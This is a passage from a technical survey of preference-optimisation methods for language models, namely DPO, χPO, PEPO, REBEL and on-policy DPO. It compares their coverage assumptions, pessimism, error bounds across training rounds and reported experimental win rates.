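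Measuring coverage step by step does not help with text. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a guarantee for preference data that depends on coverage of single steps instead of whole sequences. This can be a great improvement when different paths lead to the same state. But in a language model, the state before each token is the entire text so far, so covering the last step means covering the whole response. Xie and colleagues note that step-level and sequence-level coverability coincide in this setting.

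### Can a developer measure and control the ratio?

Rosset and colleagues concede that an explicit limit on log-probabilities may look unconventional. They argue, as do the XPO and χPO papers, that a developer can measure and control the ratio directly, but this defence is only partly right.

Measuring the ratio of a given response takes only one pass through each model, but the assumption concerns the largest ratio over all responses. Responses whose ratio is at least K have a total probability of at most 1/K under the reference policy, so a sample from that policy will almost never contain the worst cases. A sample from the new policy is more informative. If none of 10,000 such responses exceeds the limit, the developer can be 95% confident that responses above it make up less than 0.03% of that policy's output. However, the theorems require the limit to hold without exception, including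 for other policies that training might have returned, which this sample does not cover.

Enforcing the limit is harder, although Huang and colleagues point out that filtering could do it in principle. The filter would discard every policy with an implicit reward gap above 2R_max. It would never discard the target policy, whose implicit reward gaps equal the true reward gaps and so never exceed 2R_max. But nobody can list the policies a neural network can represent, or check even one of them on every possible text.

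χPO's loss instead clips each predicted reward gap to between −2R_max and 2R_max. Clipping limits how much one pair can affect the loss, but it does not limit the policy's ratios. Once a gap passes the limit, the loss for that pair is flat, and nothing in that pair pulls the gap back. The theorem for χPO therefore still needs V_max.

Clipping works better with a separate reward model. If every fitted reward lies between 0 and B, the policy that maximises the fitted reward minus the KL penalty has probability ratios of at most exp(B/β). Song and colleagues observe that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards in online reinforcement learning, whereas DPO has no natural class of policies with such a limit.

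A developer could also cap the shift of each token during generation. Keeping the total below 25 nats over 500 tokens would require a cap of 0.05 nats per token. In the president example, raising the right name from 1% to 60% takes a shift of 4.1 nats at a single decision, so this uniform cap would rule out the most useful change.

### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

The alternative to limiting every ratio is to stop the learner from relying on responses for which there is little data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the idea with a bandit problem. A learner has a fixed set of scores for several options and must choose one option. If it picks the one with the highest average score, it needs enough data on every option, because an option with very few scores may have the highest average by luck.

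Suppose scores are 0 or 1. One good response has a true average of 0.7 and 1,000 scores, while 100 mediocre responses have a true average of 0.5 and five scores each. With 96% probability, at least one mediocre response receives five 1s, and the learner ranks it above the good response.

Pessimism means choosing the option with the highest lower confidence limit. Hoeffding's inequality gives limits that hold for all 101 responses at once with 95% probability. The limit is 0.91 below the average for a response with five scores and 0.064 below it for one with 1,000. No mediocre response can have a lower limit above 0.09, while the good response's is about 0.64, so the learner picks the good one.

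The guarantee holds because the chosen option's true average is at least its lower limit, which is at least the comparator's lower limit. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the comparator's true average and its lower limit, and errors on all other options don't affect this bound. The comparator need not be the best option, so if the data barely cover the best one, the guarantee still holds against any good option that they do cover.

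For policies, the corresponding distinction is between all-policy coverage, the largest coverage coefficient in the class, and single-policy coverage, the comparator's coefficient. Plain DPO needs all-policy coverage because it treats its implicit reward as exact. The KL penalty enters DPO's loss only through log-ratios on the sampled responses, so the loss does not directly constrain the policy on responses missing from the data. Song and colleagues prove that all-policy coverage is both necessary and sufficient for DPO.

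Even an exact KL penalty restrains rare responses only weakly. Suppose a policy produces one response 5% of the time, although its reference probability is only 10^−10, and leaves all other responses in their original proportions. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then 0.95, an ordinary value, but the average ratio is about 25 million. Song and colleagues conjecture that for this reason the usual two-stage method can't succeed with single-policy coverage alone. Zhan and colleagues had already proved a guarantee under single-policy coverage by using explicit pessimism, but their algorithm requires too much computation to run on a language model.

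Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, add pessimism to the KL-penalised objective. They fit a reward and subtract an uncertainty bonus, which is large wherever reward functions that agree on the data can differ. They measure suboptimality with the KL penalty included, and prove that single-policy coverage suffices for their faster rate. They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that is proportional to single-policy coverage. The bonus is simple to compute for linear rewards but requires heuristics for neural networks.

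### χPO's change of penalty

χPO builds pessimism into the penalty, so that no one has to compute a bonus. Let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0, and penalise a policy by β times the average of f(z) over responses from the reference policy. Such a penalty is called an f-divergence, and f(z) = z log z gives the KL divergence. To find the best policy, differentiate the penalised objective with respect to the probability of each response, with a multiplier λ(x) for the condition that probabilities add up to 1. Wherever the best policy gives a response positive probability,

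r(x,y) = β f′(z) + λ(x).

The multiplier is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels from the reward difference, just as β log Z(x) does in DPO. For the KL divergence, f′(z) is log z plus a constant, which gives DPO's loss.

Huang and colleagues want a penalty that rises with the average ratio. The χ² divergence, with f(z) = (z − 1)²/2, is such a penalty, because a policy's coverage coefficient is exactly 1 plus twice its χ² divergence from the reference policy. But the derivation fails if this divergence is used on its own. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards differ by 1 and β = 0.2. For the equation to hold, their ratios must differ by 5, but they can differ by at most 2. The best policy gives the worse response zero probability, and the equation no longer holds for that response.

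Adding the KL divergence repairs this. With

f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 + z log z, the derivative is f′(z) = z + log z.

Since log z falls without limit as z approaches zero, every response keeps some probability and the equation always has a solution. Substituting the equation into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that, apart from the clipping, is DPO's with z + log z in place of log z. The logarithm in the link function, which converts ratios to rewards, needs only a positive weight, and Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for z + γ log z with any 0 < γ ≤ 1.

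The new link function limits the target's ratios much more tightly. Probabilities add up to 1 under both policies, so for each prompt some response has a ratio of at most 1, where z + log z is also at most 1. No other response's value can exceed that one's by more than R_max/β. Hence, for any response with z above 1,

z ≤ z + log z ≤ 1 + R_max/β.

The same argument with log z alone gives z ≤ exp(R_max/β). At R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the bound on z is 21 for χPO and 485 million for DPO.

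A tight limit on the probability ratio can also restrict useful changes to the policy. In the president example at β = 0.05, χPO's target gives the right name 18% of the time, while DPO's gives it almost always. Reaching 60% requires a β of about 0.015 for χPO, compared with 0.2 for DPO, so the same β has very different effects in the two methods. Over a 500-token response, a ratio of 21 allows an average shift in log-probability of only 0.006 nats per token.

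The ratio bound also changes meaning, because χPO's version contains the ratio z itself. A policy that raises each of 500 tokens by 0.05 nats needs a V_max of at least 1.25 in XPO's assumption at β = 0.05, but about 3.6 billion in χPO's. Linear dependence on V_max is therefore little help if the class contains such policies. Huang and colleagues respond that filtering the class can reduce V_max to 2R_max without losing the target. This is mathematically correct, but training a network with ordinary gradient steps does not perform this filtering, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

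### χPO's guarantee, term by term

The theorem measures expected reward without any penalty. Let C_c be the average ratio for a comparator policy, and let

s = V_max e^(2R_max) √(log(|Π|/δ)/n)

be the statistical error of the implicit reward on the data. If Π contains the target and the ratio bound holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparator at once,

suboptimality ≲ s√C_c + βC_c + s²/β.

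The first term is the reward error carried over from the data to the comparator's responses. The second is a bias, because the penalty makes χPO undervalue a comparator that the reference policy covers poorly. The third limits overoptimisation, the loss from favouring responses whose implicit reward is too high.

The proof uses the fact that any policy exactly maximises the penalised objective for its own implicit reward. The comparator therefore can't score higher than the learned policy on the learned policy's objective, which leaves two errors to bound. The comparator's error gives the first two terms of the bound. The learned policy's reward may be too high by about s√C, where C is its own coverage coefficient, but the penalty subtracts about βC. The difference s√C − βC is at most s²/(4β) for any C, so the bound doesn't depend on the learned policy's coverage.

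This step fails for the KL divergence, which is at most log C. The corresponding expression, s√C − β log C, grows without limit as C increases, so the penalty may be too small to offset the reward error on a poorly covered response.

Increasing β increases the bias but reduces overoptimisation. The two terms are equal at β = s/√C_c, where the whole bound is of order s√C_c. If C_c is unknown, setting β = s gives a bound of order sC_c. The table gives the sum of the three terms at s = 0.01, omitting constants.

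| Comparator's coverage C_c | β tuned to C_c | Bound with tuned β | Bound with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0071 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.0032 | 0.095 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

Tuning β matters little when the comparator is well covered, but a great deal when it is poorly covered. For policy classes built from a class of bounded rewards, Huang and colleagues prove that some β achieves the better rate for all comparators at once, but they know of no way to choose it from data. The formula is also of little direct use for setting β, since reaching s = 0.01 requires about 37 million comparisons with R_max = 1, V_max = 2, a million candidates and δ = 0.05.

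For penalties with a strongly convex f, which include the χ² divergence, Zhao and colleagues need on the order of log(class size)/(βε) samples and no coverage condition. Their error includes the penalty, so poor coverage already counts against a policy. To compete with a comparator on reward alone, the developer must keep the bias βC_c below about ε/2, so β can be at most about ε/(2C_c). Substituting this value gives 2C_c log(class size)/ε², the same dependence on coverage and error as in χPO's theorem.

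### Does χPO avoid overoptimisation in practice?

In Huang and colleagues' example with a safe response and two rare ones, DPO at n = 1,000 and β = 0.05 had an expected reward of 0.02 when its learned reward was wrong about the rare responses. With the same wrong reward and the same β, χPO produces the safe response 99.4% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.497, against 0.5 for always producing it. DPO does much better with a larger β, reaching 0.47 at about β = 0.14, so the example shows a large advantage for χPO, but DPO can still work with a suitable β. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

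They also compared the methods on TL;DR, a dataset of post summaries, starting from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged each trained model's summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three random seeds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
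| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting of one epoch with β = 0.05, χPO and DPO are indistinguishable. χPO is far more robust to longer training and a smaller β, though its performance also declines after four epochs at β = 0.05. χPO's stronger penalty explains part of the difference at equal β, and the χPO policies did stay closer to the reference policy. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is easier to tune safely, but it does not show that χPO beats DPO when both are well tuned.

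### PEPO: pessimism without knowing where the responses came from

χPO's theorem assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. Public datasets often violate this. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities a developer can't compute. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose an algorithm called PEPO that uses an ensemble to measure uncertainty instead.

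PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one DPO-style policy on each, with a small adjustment that shrinks reward gaps based on few labels. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the smallest probability any ensemble member gives it, after a per-prompt correction that makes the members' implicit rewards comparable.

Computing these probabilities exactly would require a sum over all texts, but PEPO can sample without that sum. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the lowest estimate falls below that member's own. This takes more draws when the members disagree more about a prompt.

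The guarantee covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, with a separate reward for every entry. Let X be the number of prompts, A the number of responses and C_c the comparator's average ratio to the unknown data distribution. Up to logarithms and powers of R_max, the suboptimality including the KL penalty is at most of order

√(C_c e^(R_max) X A² log(1/δ) / n).

A second bound, of order 1/(βn), applies when β is large and depends on the maximum ratio instead of the average. Neither bound requires the developer to know C_c. The error also grows more slowly with the reward range than in χPO's theorem, as e^(R_max/2) instead of e^(2R_max). At R_max = 5, that is a factor of 12 instead of 22,000.

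The factor A² rules out applying the theorem directly to text. With one prompt, 1,000 possible responses, C_c = 2, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 1.6 billion comparisons, even without the omitted factors. The theorem also sets L at about 3.5 log(XA²/δ). This is 59 models in this example and about 38,000 for 500-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Barla and colleagues used two or three models in their main experiments, and took the minimum token by token because exact sampling was slow. On AlpacaEval 2, PEPO's responses beat the initial model's 76.1% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 87.2% for Mistral-7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. These results are from each method's best epoch, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. The training data came from UltraFeedback, so χPO's assumption did not hold. The results support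 using ensembles, but the theorem doesn't explain them. Finding a DPO-like method with single-policy guarantees for general policy classes and unknown data remains an open problem.

### Using one-round guarantees in a loop

Training in rounds removes the difficulty that PEPO addresses, since the developer generates the responses and can compute their probabilities. The developer can use χPO in a loop by making the current policy π_t the reference policy for the next update and fitting only pairs sampled from it. The theorem then applies to that round, with the N new comparisons in place of n. The current policy has a coverage coefficient of 1 with respect to its own samples, so with β = s the update can lower expected reward by at most about 3s, up to a constant.

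Repeated rounds also relax the limit on ratios. With exact updates at β = 0.05, the probability of the right name in the president example rises from 1% to 18% in the first round and to more than 99.99% in the second. However, the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original reference policy. Keeping the original reference policy in the penalty avoids this, but the new pairs then come from a different distribution than the reference policy, so the theorem no longer applies as stated. Adding labels from earlier rounds causes the same mismatch. For preferences that no single reward explains, Huang and colleagues give a separate version of χPO based on self-play.

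Barla and colleagues say that PEPO is unsuitable as an intermediate step because it returns a sampling procedure that needs the whole ensemble. A developer could train a single model to imitate the procedure's output, but the imitation error would need its own bound.

Pessimism in the rounds before release can also prevent a developer from discovering that a rare response is good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes that pessimism keeps the learner within the current data distribution, while optimism leads it outside. A pessimistic update avoids a response with few labels, so the next round samples it rarely and collects few new labels for it. The same caution is valuable in the policy the developer releases.

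## Carrying the bound through several rounds

DNO's theorem covers a single round. If every update were exact, a result by Swamy and co-authors (2024) would guarantee that the average of the policies from all T rounds approaches one that no other policy beats. Rosset and colleagues expect the one-round errors to add to this guarantee, which is reasonable but does not follow from their theorem.

The president example shows why. At β = 0.33, an exact DNO update doubles the odds of the right name, so ten exact updates raise its probability from 1% to 91%. Suppose instead that training fails in every round and returns the policy it started from. Each round's target gives the right name a probability of 2%, so the total variation error per round is just under 0.01. The ten errors sum to less than 0.1, yet the learned policy ends up 0.9 away from the result of ten exact updates. Halving the probability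 of a rare response moves a policy very little in total variation, even when training should promote that response. A proof for many rounds therefore has to control errors in log-probability on the responses that good policies produce, and this requires coverage.

### Additive errors in REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, prove a bound of this kind. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy π_t and another from a base distribution μ, which may be a fixed dataset or π_t itself. It looks up both rewards in a reward model. It then fits the new policy by least squares, so that the difference between the two values of β log(π/π_t) matches the difference in reward. Like DNO, REBEL uses the previous policy as the reference for each update. (The paper writes 1/η for β.)

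The theorem assumes that the mean squared error of this fit is at most s² in every round, measured on pairs like those in the data. Then at least one of the T policies has an expected reward within

2A √(D/T) + s √(10C)

of any comparator's. C is the comparator's largest probability ratio to μ, and D is the log of the number of possible responses. A is the furthest that the fitted reward of any response can be from its average under the current policy, so it plays the role of V_max.

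Let Δ be the fitted reward minus the true reward. The proof first writes the mean squared error on pairs as the sum of the variance of Δ under π_t, its variance under μ, and the squared difference between its means under π_t and μ. Each term is at most s².

Next, the proof tracks the KL divergence from the comparator to the current policy. A response's advantage is its fitted reward minus the average fitted reward under π_t. Each update lowers the divergence by at least the comparator's mean advantage divided by β, less A²/β². The divergence starts at no more than D and can't become negative, so the comparator's mean advantages over T rounds sum to at most βD + TA²/β. Setting β = A√(T/D) minimises this expression at 2A√(TD), and dividing by T gives the first term of the bound. The second term accounts for the error from replacing fitted advantages with true ones on the comparator's responses.

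Both of the paper's terms can be made smaller. For 500-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, D is about 5,400, but the proof still works if D is replaced by the KL divergence from the comparator to the starting policy, which is 4.6 for the policy that always writes the right name. The factor of 10 can also be reduced to 1, because the squared error in the advantages under μ equals the sum of the second and third pieces above, which is at most s².

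Errors in REBEL therefore add across rounds rather than multiply, so the average loss over T rounds includes the average of the rounds' errors. The guarantee covers the average or best of the T policies, and the last one may be worse. A developer who wants a single policy has to choose among them using validation data, as Rosset and colleagues recommend for DNO.

The 1/√T rate comes from using smaller steps to limit reliance on the fitted reward. With exact updates and a fixed reward, T rounds at β give the same policy as one update at β/T, so the loss is at most βD/T. With fitted rewards, the final policy may favour responses that no earlier round sampled, and the theorem does not bound the error on those responses. Smaller steps let the proof count errors only under π_t and μ, where there are data.

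### Splitting a fixed budget between rounds

REBEL's theorem treats the reward model as given, so extra rounds cost computation but no labels. If each round instead collects N fresh comparisons and fits linear rewards with d features, s² is of order κ²d/N, where κ is the slope factor from the sigmoid. With n comparisons split evenly over T rounds, N = n/T and the bound becomes

a/√T + b√(T/n),

where a = 2A√D and b is of order κ√(Cd). More rounds shrink the first term, but they leave fewer comparisons for each fit. The best choice is T = (a/b)√n, which gives an error of 2√(ab)/n^(1/4). Halving the error then takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of the usual four. The table uses a million comparisons with a = 4 and b = 10, which are optimistic values.

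| Rounds | Comparisons per round | First term | Second term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| 25 | 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2,500 | 400 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The bound is too weak to be useful at four rounds, the case closest to practice. The even split is realistic. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), iterative DPO typically gives each of its T rounds a separate 1/T of the prompts.

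Keeping old labels can improve the rate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an online method that adds one comparison per round and refits the reward to all the comparisons so far. With N comparisons per round, the fit after t rounds uses tN comparisons, so its error is of order b/√(tN), which averages about 2b/√n over the run. Extra rounds no longer reduce accuracy, and with enough of them the whole bound falls as 1/√n.

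This calculation assumes that old data are as relevant as new data. In the worst case they are not, because only 1/t of the pooled comparisons came from the current policy. The mean squared error on that policy's responses can be t times the average, which cancels the gain exactly. XPO also refits to all its data, but it still achieves a 1/√n rate up to logarithms because its bound uses coverability. When coverability is small, policies can't keep moving to responses that every earlier policy rarely produced.

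Whether old labels stay valid also depends on the target. Under the Bradley-Terry model the rewards never change, so an old label is as good as a new one. In DNO the reward is a win rate against the current policy. When the right name's probability rises from 1% to 60%, the wrong name's win rate falls from 0.50 to 0.36, so a developer can't reuse old win rates. The individual comparisons are still correct, so the developer can fit a preference model to them and use it to recompute the win rates.

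The best direct evidence on pooling comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. In each round, they collected labels on 1,000 instructions and trained a much smaller reward model. They compared using only the newest labels, pooling all labels, and sampling a mixture of fixed size from all rounds. Pooling produced by far the highest true reward. All three options need the same number of labels, so pooling only adds training time for the reward model, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

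### When sampling improves its own coverage

In REBEL and DNO, each policy builds on the last, so an error in a log-probability persists until a later round corrects it. Kim and colleagues analyse a version of on-policy DPO that avoids this problem. Every round keeps the original reference policy in the loss and the same target π*, and fits the whole policy afresh to the newest batch. An earlier error affects the next policy only by changing which responses that batch contains. A better policy samples more informative pairs, and fitting to those pairs improves the policy further.

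The analysis uses policies of the form π_ref exp(θ·φ)/Z, where φ is a known vector of d features with length at most 1 and θ is a vector of weights with length at most R. This R is not the ratio bound in DNO's theorem. The target policy π* has weights θ*. Coverage is measured by C(r), the largest possible ratio, in any direction, of the features' variance under π* to their variance under a policy whose weights are within distance r of θ*. C(r) equals 1 at r = 0 and is at most e^(2r).

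Suppose the current weights are within r_old of θ*. After a round with N comparisons, the new weights are, with high probability, within r_new, where

r_new² = M R² C(r_old) / N.

This form takes β = 1/R, which keeps the true rewards within a fixed range. M is 52e⁴(d/λ) log(9N/δ), where λ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction under π*. The recursion holds only if r_new is at most R/2.

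The derivation starts from the maximum likelihood bound on the mean squared error in reward differences, applied to pairs from the current policy. Because both responses in a pair come from the same policy, this error is twice the variance of the reward error under that policy. Replacing this variance with the variance under π* multiplies the bound by C(r_old), and dividing by λ converts the result into a distance between weights.

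The table follows the recursion for R = 10 and C(r) = e^r, with 88,000 comparisons per round and M set to 1.

| Rounds completed | Distance from θ* at most | Coverage factor for the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 148 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 1.03 |

Progress accelerates as coverage improves, then stops at a floor of R/√N that only a larger batch can lower. If all 352,000 comparisons had come from the starting policy, the same formula would give a distance of 2.5. The batch size must also exceed a threshold for the bound to improve. With 22,000 comparisons per round, the recursion returns 10 every time, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

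The convergence theorem states this for any shrink factor q below 1. If N is at least of order M C(R)/q², then after T rounds

KL(π̂ ‖ π*) ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ max( e² M R²/(q²N), R² q^(2T) ).

The second term falls geometrically with the number of rounds, so the bound approaches the first term. Since suboptimality under J_β equals β times this divergence, a policy with weights within 0.1 of θ* at β = 0.1 is suboptimal by at most 0.001 in J_β.

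### The lower bound for data from the starting policy

Kim and colleagues give a lower bound of order C/ε² for methods that learn only from the starting policy's pairs, which shows that the gain comes from resampling. Their construction has one prompt and d responses, each with its own feature. The possible targets are all close to uniform, but the starting policy almost never generates some of the responses. Only about one pair in C contains a response whose reward the learner needs to estimate, and estimating it to within ε takes about 1/ε² such pairs. If another model generated the responses, that model's coverage replaces C.

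On-policy DPO pays for poor coverage once per round instead of once per unit of precision. Its total is of order

max( R²/ε², C log(R/ε) ),

up to further logarithms. At R = 10, ε = 0.1 and C = e^10, or about 22,000, the two requirements are as follows, with constants dropped.

| Data | Formula | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy only | C/ε² | 2.2 million |
| On-policy, final precision | R²/ε² | 10,000 |
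| On-policy, overcoming poor coverage | C log(R/ε) | 101,000 |

On-policy training needs the larger of its two sample counts, and this is still about 22 times fewer samples than training on the starting policy's data needs. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the requirement for the starting policy's data to 220 million samples, while the on-policy requirement rises only to 1 million.

Dropping the constants makes the on-policy result look stronger than it is. With ten features and the largest possible λ, M is about 9 million, so the proof guarantees that roughly 900 billion comparisons are enough at ε = 0.1. The lower bound for the other method is far smaller, at 2.2 million. The theorem proves that on-policy DPO has an advantage when C is very large, but it does not show that on-policy DPO needs fewer comparisons at R = 10.

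It also rests on strong assumptions. The features are fixed, whereas training all of a language model's weights changes them. Labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the policy class must contain the target, and C(r) must grow in a regular way. Features must also vary in every direction under π*, which is hard to satisfy when the target is sharply peaked. In the president example, with one feature that marks the right name, λ is 0.24 at β = 0.2 but only 0.0045 at β = 0.1, where the target almost always writes the right name. Finally, the first batch must be above the threshold, so on-policy sampling still needs on the order of C comparisons before coverage starts to improve.

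### Changing the batch size and designing the pairs

Equal batches waste labels in the middle of the run. To halve the distance from θ*, a round needs a number of comparisons proportional to C(r)/r². This number is large at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the remaining distance is small. The table applies the recursion to the same example, with M again set to 1.

| Distance before the round | Distance after | Comparisons needed |
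|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 88,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2,400 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 780 |
| 1.25 | 0.63 | 890 |
| 0.63 | 0.1 | 19,000 |

The total is 111,000, compared with 264,000 for three equal batches of 88,000. Kim and colleagues prove that when C(r) grows faster than r², a developer can shrink the batches geometrically and finish with one large batch. The total is then of the same order as the first and last batches together, and the number of rounds grows only as log R. Developers won't know C(r) in real runs, but they can still follow the qualitative advice to collect more labels early, while the model rarely writes good responses, and again at the end.

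A second proposal removes C from the bound. In each of two rounds, half the samples come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, which the developer computes before training. This distribution is a statistical optimal design, meaning that it spreads the samples to make the least certain prediction about any response as accurate as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that there is always a design whose worst-case variance factor is d. Comparisons give information only about differences between responses to the same prompt, so Kim and colleagues centre the features for each prompt and obtain a factor of at most d².

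The design makes the first round's estimate reasonably accurate in every direction, so the resulting policy covers π* well. Samples from that policy then give a precise estimate in the second round. Each round needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, with no dependence on C or λ, where ε is the distance from θ* weighted by the feature variances under π*. An earlier exploration method by Xiong et al. uses batches of about d/ε² but needs on the order of d rounds.

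The theorem requires ε to be at most of order 1/d, so each round needs at least about d³R² comparisons. With R = 10, this is 100,000 comparisons for 10 features and 7 trillion for 4,096. The developer must also compute a separate design over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for text. The result shows that well-chosen pairs can in principle replace many rounds of sampling, but the method isn't yet practical for a language model.

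### Resetting the reference policy

Using the previous policy as the reference changes what training converges to, even with perfect data. Each exact update multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so after T rounds with a fixed reward

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(T r(x,y)/β).

At β = 1 in the president example, the best policy under J_β gives the right name a probability of 2.7%. If each round resets the reference, the probability rises to 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten. Kim and colleagues call this a flaw in REBEL, because the policy eventually collapses onto the response with the highest reward and loses the spread of the target distribution. REBEL's theorem measures expected reward with no KL penalty, so by that measure the collapse is intended. It is a failure only if the developer wants the policy that maximises J_β, or if the reward is wrong.

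The second case is more serious. Suppose a model writes two responses equally often, and the first is truly better by 0.5, but the judge overrates the second by 0.7. One update at β = 1 raises the worse response's probability to 55%, and twenty updates with resets raise it to 98%. The judge's small bias, which does little harm in one round, determines the final policy after twenty.

Keeping the original reference in the loss prevents this. Kim and colleagues also propose a version that still builds on the previous policy but subtracts a penalty, β₀ log(π_t/π_ref), from the reward before each update. Gao and colleagues had already added a penalty of this form in their summarisation experiments, so the criticism applies to the update in their theorem and not to that implementation. With the penalty, one round changes the log-ratio to the original reference by

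new log-ratio = (1 − β₀/β) × old log-ratio + r/β,

up to a constant for each prompt. If β₀ is less than β, repeated rounds converge to a log-ratio of r/β₀, which belongs to the best policy under the KL coefficient β₀. Old errors fade by the same factor each round. With the summarisation settings, β = 1 and β₀ = 0.05, half of an error is gone after about 14 updates.

Whether errors add or shrink therefore depends on the reference policy and the kind of error. Sampling error differs from round to round, while a biased judge or a policy class that doesn't contain the target can cause errors in the same direction every round. The first row of the table also assumes that the batch is above the coverage threshold.

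| Reference policy in each round | Independent sampling errors | Error common to all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the whole policy refitted | Shrink to a floor set by the batch size | Stays the same size |
| Previous policy | Add up as √T, while the true reward adds up as T | Adds up as T |
| Previous policy, with a penalty towards the original | Older errors fade | Levels off |

### Experiments over several rounds

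Kim and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using prompts from UltraFeedback and a reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled to adjust for the evaluator's bias toward long answers. The starting model scored 32.0%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO, original reference | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | not run | not run |
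| REBEL, reset reference | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with a penalty towards the original | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

Off-policy DPO reached 41.3% after three passes through its data, so on-policy sampling added about 4 points. Off-policy REBEL reached 33.9% after five passes. The gain from on-policy sampling is better supported than the prediction about resets. REBEL's decline after the third round matches that prediction, but it is less than 1 point, which is probably smaller than the standard error of each score.

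They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, with five runs per method. On-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's pairs levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. In this experiment, on-policy training received five times as many labelled pairs, so the extra labels, rather than better coverage, could explain part of the difference. The reward model also labelled each pair by its scores, without the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

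Gao and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off when REBEL used the whole UltraFeedback dataset in every round, training on the best and worst of five sampled responses. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate went from 48.3% to 50.0% and then 49.7%. The score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 34.5 to 30.4 and then 30.0, but stayed above the starting model's 22.3. They suspect overfitting to the repeated training prompts.

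Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured the effect of label noise. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds of DPO on conversations from Anthropic's dataset of helpful responses, resetting the reference each round. The first round used the dataset's human-labelled pairs. After each round, the current model wrote new responses, and a larger reward model scored them to form the next round's pairs. In every round, they flipped a fixed fraction of the labels at random. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

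| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

At 70%, most labels favour the worse response, so every round pushes the policy in the same wrong direction and the losses add up. At 50%, where the labels are uninformative, the policy drifts slightly. The results at 10% and 30% are more surprising because most labels are still right, so with unlimited data each round should improve the policy. The fall of 1.8 points at 10% could be chance, since the test set has only about 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from UltraFeedback the win rate dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%. A likely reason is that the model fits the errors in its 12,000 training examples.

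To remedy this, Fu and Xue use a reference policy that averages the weights of the starting model and all later ones, in proportions learned from the preference data. This raised the third-round win rate to 68.4% with 10% of labels flipped and to 70.8% with none flipped. Without averaging, a loss corrected for the known flip rate reached 65.9% at 10%, so better handling of the noise provides much of the benefit. Fu and Xue did not test iterative DPO with the starting model as a fixed reference, which would have shown how much of the decline comes from resetting the reference.

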